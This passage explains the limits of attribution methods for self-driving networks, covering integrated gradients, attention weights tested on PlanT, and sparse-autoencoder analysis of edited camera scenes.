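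Consider two networks with a single input x:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + 3x(1-x)$$

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. If x then increases from 1 to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1, while the output of g falls to 0.77. Someone who knows only the score can't predict whether increasing x will raise or lower the output.

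The same trick works in a large network. The extra term 3x(1 − x) is zero at both the baseline and the actual input, and integrated gradients give it a score of zero. Adding this term to any network therefore leaves the whole map unchanged but can reverse the effect of a small change in one pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that when the set of possible networks is rich enough to include such cases, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring this kind of behaviour. Integrated gradients can still be useful under these theorems. Trained networks may rarely behave like g, and a user who knew this could learn something from the map, though the map alone doesn't guarantee a correct inference. Running the network again with x = 1.1 answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise note that once the user has a definite question, repeated runs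 can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

The theorems don't apply directly to I-GOS or VisualBackProp, because neither method's values add up to the change in output. I-GOS finds its mask by a search, and VisualBackProp never uses the output. This isn't much of an advantage, because neither method shows whether a slightly higher x would raise or lower the output. The best I-GOS mask would remove x in both f and g, which correctly shows only that the output depends on x. VisualBackProp can't show the direction of any effect.

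### Does attention find the objects that matter?

Many recent driving systems use transformers. A transformer updates its representation of each element by mixing in information from the others, and its attention weights set how much each one contributes. People often treat these weights as a built-in explanation, assuming that the objects with the highest weights influenced the car.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this assumption on more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. The driving model was PlanT 2.0, which receives a list of nearby objects along with a map of the road. This made it possible to delete one vehicle at a time and keep everything else the same. For each object o, the researchers measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average distance between the old and new planned paths, d. They combined the two into a relevance score:

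$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{d_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

An object counts as relevant if its score is above 1. For example, if deleting a car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 m, its score is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant. The two limits come from a control test that only reordered the list of objects. Reordering changed PlanT's plan a little, and 99% of those changes were below the limits.

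The researchers then tried to find the relevant objects from attention alone. They ranked the objects by their attention scores and looked for a sharp drop in the ranking. Everything above the drop counted as relevant. These are the results when they added up the attention weights from all layers:

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
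|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention nearly always found the relevant object on a simple road, mainly because it tended to select the vehicle directly ahead. That vehicle often made no difference to the plan, which is why precision was so low. When two objects mattered, attention found only about half of them. In one example at an intersection, it selected a car driving away and missed one crossing the model's path.

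The table makes attention look better than it is, because the recall and precision figures come from different thresholds. A low threshold selected more of the relevant objects but also many irrelevant ones, and a high threshold selected fewer of both.

However, deleting one object at a time can miss objects that matter together. Suppose two stopped cars block the lane, one just behind the other. Deleting either may hardly change the plan, because the other still blocks the way. Both would then count as irrelevant, and selecting them would lower attention's precision. The 2 m/s limit also excludes smaller effects that a passenger would notice. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable choices.

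Lusvarghi and Gozalvez didn't test I-GOS or VisualBackProp, but their result is a reason for caution about VisualBackProp. Like the attention methods they tried, it reads values from inside the network without measuring how those values affect the output. One of those methods also multiplies the layers together, as VisualBackProp does. Multiplying the layers was more selective than adding them, but it missed more of the relevant objects.

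### Editing the scene

Deleting a car from PlanT's input is easy because the input is a list, but for a network that takes a photograph, someone has to edit the picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that plans a path from a single front camera. They used an image-editing model to change details such as the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop sign, and kept the car's past motion and intended route the same.

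They measured the effect inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, which translates the network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded consistently to traffic lights and stop signs. When the researchers strengthened individual features, the planned path changed in predictable ways, such as more braking or a tighter curve. These results link a detail in the picture to a feature and the feature to the car's behaviour, which no saliency map does.

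They also measured how much of the variation in these features came from the image. They ran 9,000 images with three intended routes and two versions of the car's past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the past motion. These figures describe the internal features, not the final path, but they show a limit of both I-GOS and VisualBackProp, whose maps of the image can't reveal that a car turned left mainly because of its intended route.

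An image-editing model may change more than it should, such as the shadows around a stop sign, and the network might respond to those extra changes instead. Bojarski's team avoided this in the PilotNet test by shifting existing pixels, but this left a seam in the image. Deleting an object from a list avoids both problems, but works only for models that receive a list of objects.

Someone also has to decide what to edit. If a scene has 20 vehicles, a program can delete each in turn. A photograph has too many possible regions to try them all, so a map could save time by narrowing the choice. To test this, a researcher could give one group of developers a VisualBackProp or I-GOS map and another group only a list of detected objects, then count how many edits each group needs to find a planted fault.
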